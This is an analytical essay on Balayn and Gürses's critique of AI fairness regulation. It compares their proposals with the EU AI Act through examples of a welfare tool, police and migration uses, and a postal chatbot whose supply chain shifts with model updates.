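Balayn and Gürses wanted the people subject to a system's outputs and the organisations that adopt it to be able to trigger internal and independent audits, with public results. They also wanted supervisory bodies to help affected communities contest harmful systems and obtain redress. The final Act is closer to this than the Commission's draft, which lacked the right to complain, the right to an explanation and the fundamental rights impact assessment. But a person who complains can only ask for an investigation, and the authority decides whether to open one.

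Courts may offer a more direct way to challenge such systems. In a note, Balayn and Gürses mention the case of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society organisations challenged it, and in 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it. The judges found that the law violated the right to private life because it lacked transparency and adequate safeguards. The claimants did not have to prove a statistical gap between groups, and their win ended the use of the system.

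### Participation in audits but not in design

A city could also invite benefit claimants to help design the tool. Balayn and Gürses left such participatory design out of their report because they think it usually serves to make more and better AI products, and so is unlikely to lead people to decide against building one. They would rather hold existing organisations, such as the city, responsible for adopting technology in ways that serve people and reduce inequality. They think technology companies bypass these organisations when the companies claim to be the ones serving communities.

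They do want domain experts, end users and affected communities to take part in audits. An audit differs from a design workshop, where participants have usually come to improve the tool, because its participants can conclude that the city should stop using it, at least if a failed audit has the consequences the authors propose. The authors also warn against "predatory inclusion", a term they borrow from Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's work on American housing, where the end of formal exclusion led to new forms of exploitation. The danger here is that companies use people's unpaid knowledge to refine a system that harms them.

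The argument is persuasive about vendor-run workshops. It is less persuasive when the city consults claimants before deciding whether to buy a tool, because claimants could then reject it. Claimants may also know things that an auditor would discover only after the tool had caused harm, such as which documents homeless people cannot produce.

### What the Act bans

Some systems are unlawful whatever their audit results. The city's tool would probably fall under the ban on social scoring if it scored residents on years of unrelated behaviour, such as returning library books late, and the city cut their benefits as a result. The ban would not cover an ordinary assessment of income and rent.

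Balayn and Gürses wanted to ban software that claims to infer sexuality or criminality from a photograph, among other systems. The Act bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. These provisions cover much of what Balayn and Gürses had in mind.

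The largest difference concerns emotion recognition and lie detection, which the authors include among technologies based on pseudo-scientific assumptions. The legislators express serious concern in the recitals about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, but they banned it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Lie detectors for police and migration authorities are on the high-risk list. A firm may therefore sell one for use at the border if the detector meets the requirements on data, documentation and accuracy. The authors considered this kind of technical remedy inadequate for such systems.

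The authors also wanted a process for restricting or halting harmful systems already in use. Market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Banning a whole category of systems takes new legislation, although the Commission must review the list of bans every year.

### Are police and migration authorities exempt?

The AI Act has no general exemption for law enforcement and migration authorities, although Balayn and Gürses describe them in *Misguided* as "exempt from the AI Act". The Act's high-risk list includes police tools for judging the reliability of evidence and migration tools for examining asylum and visa applications. As public bodies, these authorities must also assess how such systems affect fundamental rights. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the high-risk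 uses whose rules the EU postponed, so those rules must cover police.

The Act does exclude systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this applies whoever uses them, including the police. Several narrower provisions also favour police and migration authorities:

- They register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the EU database, which the public can't read.
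- In an urgent case, police may start using a high-risk system that has not completed its conformity assessment. They must request authorisation without undue delay, and stop and discard the results if the regulator refuses.
- Two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.
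- Police may use live facial recognition in public places, which the Act otherwise bans for law enforcement, to search for certain victims, prevent specific grave threats or find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.
- AI components of the EU's large border and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if they were already in service before a cut-off date.

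The authors' worry about weak accountability is therefore better founded than the way they word it. A housing charity can look up the city's welfare tool in the public database and read a summary of its impact assessment. A refugee organisation that suspects a border authority of using a faulty risk assessment tool can complain to a regulator, but it can't look up the tool in the public database first.

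## A postal chatbot: regulating how AI is produced

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover the loan model and the welfare tool, but not a chatbot that tells customers where their parcels are. Balayn and Gürses still make this chatbot the main example in *Misguided* because they think its worst problems come from how companies produce and update software.

### The chain behind the chatbot

People who had lost a parcel used to ask at the post office counter. Over the past two decades, postal services have moved much of this work to websites and telephone menus. This saved money, but it shut out some older and disabled people and left customers to sort out their own problems. Balayn and Gürses note that policymakers saw nothing to regulate in this change until such services began to use AI.

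Postal services also changed how they obtained software. They used to buy it, commission it or write it themselves, and many of these projects failed. Now they tend to rent it from a company that runs it on remote servers. The company monitors how people use the software, tries out new features and sends updates to thousands of clients. The chatbot in the example depends on several such suppliers:

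- Salesforce, a business software company, provides the chatbot and may have fine-tuned the model on the postal service's data.
- OpenAI supplies the underlying language model.
- Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips provide the computing power to train that model.
- Crowd workers, hired through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, label or write training examples.

The postal service is the deployer. It may not know who all these suppliers are, or when one of them changes something.

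### When the model changes

The authors warn that if Salesforce misses an update to OpenAI's model, the chatbot may start giving nonsensical answers about parcels and respond to some groups of customers but not others. The example is invented to show how this could happen, and they don't cite a real case.

Suppose the chatbot answers a question only if the model's confidence score reaches 70. It answers 90 out of 100 questions from fluent writers and 70 out of 100 from people writing in a second language. Salesforce closes the gap by lowering the cut-off to 60 for the second group. OpenAI then releases a new model that gives higher scores to fluent messages and lower scores to the rest.

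| Version | Fluent writers answered | Second-language writers answered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one cut-off | 90 | 70 | 20 points |
| Old model, lower cut-off for second-language writers | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| New model, same two cut-offs | 95 | 65 | 30 points |

The gap is now wider than it was before the repair, although Salesforce has changed nothing. Salesforce could also undo a repair by OpenAI if it fine-tuned the corrected model on the postal service's old records. To keep the chatbot fair, the companies would have to retest the whole chain after every significant change.

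Salesforce can reduce the risk by testing the new model before switching, since model suppliers often let business customers stay on the old version for a while. But the supplier decides when to retire it.

Balayn and Gürses expect the largest companies to cope best with this work because they control more of the chain. They say that with privacy by design, companies that run digital infrastructure used privacy technology to strengthen their own position. They fear that demands for trustworthy AI could similarly increase the power of the companies that regulators want to restrain.

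### Evidence from inside the supply chain

Balayn later studied such chains without Gürses. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 71 people at 12 private organisations that develop, sell or use services built on large language models. The researchers asked about people's daily work and their dealings with other companies, but avoided prompting them about trust. They then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

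The interviews support the worry about missed updates. One AI researcher said that some product managers and customers didn't realise how often these systems change, so they didn't reconsider their trust after an update. Three developers who knew this never trusted the service, because any update could make it worse. Companies also left problems for others to fix. A product manager said people assume that someone further along will deal with a problem, so it "gets kicked down the line, and is never addressed".

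The chains involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, too many for a customer to check each one. Some participants therefore relied on a supplier's reputation or a long business relationship. Others relied on organisations they did not trust. Thirteen employees of providers distrusted their employer over the ethics of its services but stayed to keep their jobs. Balayn and colleagues connect this to unequal power but acknowledge that participants did not talk about power directly.

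The study shows how such failures can arise but not how common they are. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for just two providers of language models, and only 13 were based in Europe. The sample included no public bodies like the postal service and no developers of foundation models like OpenAI. Balayn and two of her co-authors also listed affiliations with ServiceNow, which the paper names alongside Salesforce as an example of a provider. That may have helped them reach insiders, but it also gave them a link to the industry they were studying.

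### Who pays for cheaper customer service

In *Beyond Debiasing*, Balayn and Gürses take what they call the production view, looking at AI as a business and asking who bears the burdens of producing it. A company may consider its chatbot a success if fewer customers phone the call centre. A bias audit could find that the chatbot serves every group equally but miss the extra work it has given all of them. People with disabilities may lose most when human help disappears. Balayn and Gürses also foresee two-tier services, in which some people see a human expert and the rest get a machine.

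Producing AI also harms workers. Piecework may replace call-centre jobs, with people training chatbots at home on computers they bought themselves, sometimes under surveillance. The authors cite a study of 3,500 workers in 75 countries, which found that such workers remain invisible, poorly regulated and badly paid. They also point to the environmental harm from computing, which uses fossil fuels, water and mined minerals for hardware. Climate change harms poorer people most, though they use little of the technology.

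This evidence shows that the harms exist, but not how much AI adds to them. Some of the labour research concerns Uber drivers in Montreal, and one source on pollution from data centres is a 2015 article about watching Netflix. The authors give no estimate of AI's share. They could reply that the same industry produces all these services, but a legislator would still have to decide whether a law on AI should address these harms.

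The authors' infrastructural view concerns dependence on a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate cloud computing, and in the authors' account the same three and Apple dominate the operating systems of phones and computers. Most organisations can't afford to build their own models, so they rent them. Once many organisations rely on the same model, its categories become hard to challenge. The authors also mention an opposing argument, that rented computing lowers fixed costs and helps new firms enter the market. Both can be true, since a new chatbot company may start cheaply and still depend on the same clouds as its rivals.

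The organisational view concerns what happens to the institutions that adopt AI. Balayn and Gürses write that universities that relied on outside services for remote teaching during the pandemic stopped investing in their own systems and replaced technical experts with licence managers. Without those experts, a university finds it harder to leave its supplier. They also describe how the South African government came to depend on a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay out welfare. The company's owner, Net1, let its other subsidiaries market products to recipients and deduct the price from their welfare accounts.

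A postal service could lose knowledge in a similar way. If it closes its call centre, it may have nobody left who knows why parcels go missing and can tell when the chatbot is wrong. This is a forecast, and the authors write that it remains to be seen how strong such organisations will be.

### The remedies

Balayn and Gürses want the repeated audits to cover the whole supply chain. They also want providers to test a shared model in each setting where an organisation uses it. Their example is Rekognition, Amazon's image recognition service, which hundreds of government agencies use for different purposes. For the chatbot, this means testing on the questions postal customers ask, as well as on OpenAI's general benchmarks.

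They want the law to cover harm to workers and the environment during production, and public bodies to consider such harm when they decide what to buy. Deployers should be responsible for discriminatory results even if they bought the system. In return, they should be able to demand a model adapted to their needs and seek redress from a supplier that harms them. This combination is sensible, because a postal service that has to compensate customers for an error that began at OpenAI or Salesforce needs some way to recover the cost.

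### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

Balayn and Gürses call it "promising" that the final Act distributes duties along the value chain, but they doubt that this can restrain an industry that took decades to develop. The main provision is Article 25, which EU legislators strengthened in 2026. The amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. According to a law firm's note, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes emerged in the final negotiations and were not in any institution's original position.

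These duties don't help the postal service, because its chatbot isn't high-risk. Suppose a city's welfare tool runs on the same OpenAI model, so that one update could disrupt both systems. Under the Act, the firm that makes the welfare tool can insist on a written agreement, while Salesforce has to rely on whatever terms it can negotiate for the chatbot.

The Act also covers updates to high-risk systems more fully than the authors suggest when they write that its monitoring rules do not account for them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists a duty for providers to tell deployers about changes they have planned in advance and about maintenance, including software updates. Providers must also monitor these systems after sale, and an unplanned change that affects compliance can require a new conformity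 assessment. None of these rules apply to ordinary chatbots, so the authors are right about those.

Article 25 also covers a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. If the postal service used its chatbot to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Salesforce would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. But Salesforce can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exemption is reasonable if customers ignore the warning, but it also lets a supplier avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its standard terms.

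The rules on general-purpose models apply more widely, because they don't depend on how the model is used. OpenAI must keep its technical documentation up to date and give companies such as Salesforce the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. But even the extra duties for models that may pose systemic risks don't require OpenAI to test each update on postal customers or tell the postal service about it in advance.

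The disclosure rule for chatbots already applies. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the 2026 postponement does not cover it. A customer may therefore know that she is talking to a machine but not why it stopped recognising her requests last week.

### Energy and labour

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must record or estimate how much energy a model consumes and give the figure to the AI Office on request. They don't have to publish it, and the Act doesn't limit energy use. The Act leaves further measures to technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report their energy and water use each year, but not how much each model uses.

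The Act contains even less about the people who prepare the data. Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for labelling data, as the text in Osborne Clarke shows, but only as part of quality management. The Act has no requirements on labellers' pay, hours or safety. It may still protect some of them, because software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or monitors their performance is high-risk. A labelling platform that manages its workers with such software will have duties concerning the software from December 2027, but not concerning working conditions as a whole.

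### Other EU laws

Several other laws cover parts of the chain.

| Law | Possible use in the chatbot's supply chain | Important limit | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Helps platform workers claim employee status and challenge automated decisions | Covers only work done in the EU | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt national rules |
| Data Act | Makes it easier to move data between cloud and software services | A new supplier must still adapt and test its own model | In application since September 2025; ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
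| Digital Markets Act | Restricts how designated "gatekeepers" use their market power | Covers a cloud service only if the Commission designates it | Gatekeeper duties since March 2024; investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds opened in November 2025 |
| Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Makes very large companies address human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains | Limited to companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; for foreign companies, only EU turnover counts | From July 2029 |
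| Product Liability Directive | Lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software, including updates | Gives businesses no claim for their own losses | For products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

These laws weaken the claim that production escapes regulation, but they leave large gaps. The Platform Work Directive doesn't help a worker in Kenya who labels data for a European chatbot. The due diligence law could eventually help that worker, if one of the companies in the supply chain is large enough. The Data Act makes it easier for the postal service to leave Salesforce, but it may then choose another chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. None of the five laws gives the postal service a general right to refuse an update or recover the cost of a bad one, so it has to negotiate these rights in its contract.

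### Are AI's advances incremental?

Balayn and Gürses ask what is specific to AI here and answer, "Not a lot!" They acknowledge that AI models produce partly random outputs, invent facts and can leak private data, and that retraining a model is easier than programming each new feature by hand. But they see AI services as the latest stage in decades of digitalisation and write that such steps hardly qualify as technical breakthroughs.

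This was easier to believe in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. About a year later, the best score had risen to 41.3% (Anthropic 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Even if each technical step was small, together they have greatly increased what companies can delegate to a machine.

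The argument about dependence still holds. Fast progress gives suppliers reason to replace models more often and the postal service more reason to accept the replacements. A high score on freelance projects also doesn't show that a chatbot will treat customers fairly or behave the same way after an update.

The advice to shift attention away from models is harder to defend. The postal service could keep the same contract, cloud and supplier while a new model let the chatbot settle compensation claims or redirect parcels. The new model would change the risks, and regulators would need to know what it could do. This is a good reason to keep the Act's duties to evaluate the most capable models, alongside any new rules on production.

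Progress also complicates the forecast that companies would use low-paid workers to make up for AI's failures. If models take over much of that work too, some of those workers may lose their income altogether, and better conditions on labelling platforms won't help them.

### A target without a rule

Balayn and Gürses tell policymakers to regulate production environments but do not draft a rule or say which companies it should cover. A rule covering all software that companies update continually would reach far beyond AI. By their count, more than 300 million websites use one such service, Google Analytics.

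Balayn and colleagues come closer to a usable rule. They suggest that when nobody can fully test a language model before release, its producer could be responsible for continuing to test and correct the service afterwards. Legislators could turn this into specific rights for public services. A supplier might have to give 60 days' notice of a new model, let the postal service test it, and keep the old version available in the meantime. Urgent security fixes would be exempt. If the supplier switched models without notice, it would pay for the resulting damage.

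Such a rule would deal with the missed update whether or not the chatbot was high-risk. But it would be expensive, because suppliers would have to run old and new models side by side. OpenAI and Microsoft could afford this more easily than a small competitor, so the rule might increase the concentration that the authors want to reduce. Legislators could exempt small suppliers, but that would leave those suppliers' customers with less protection.
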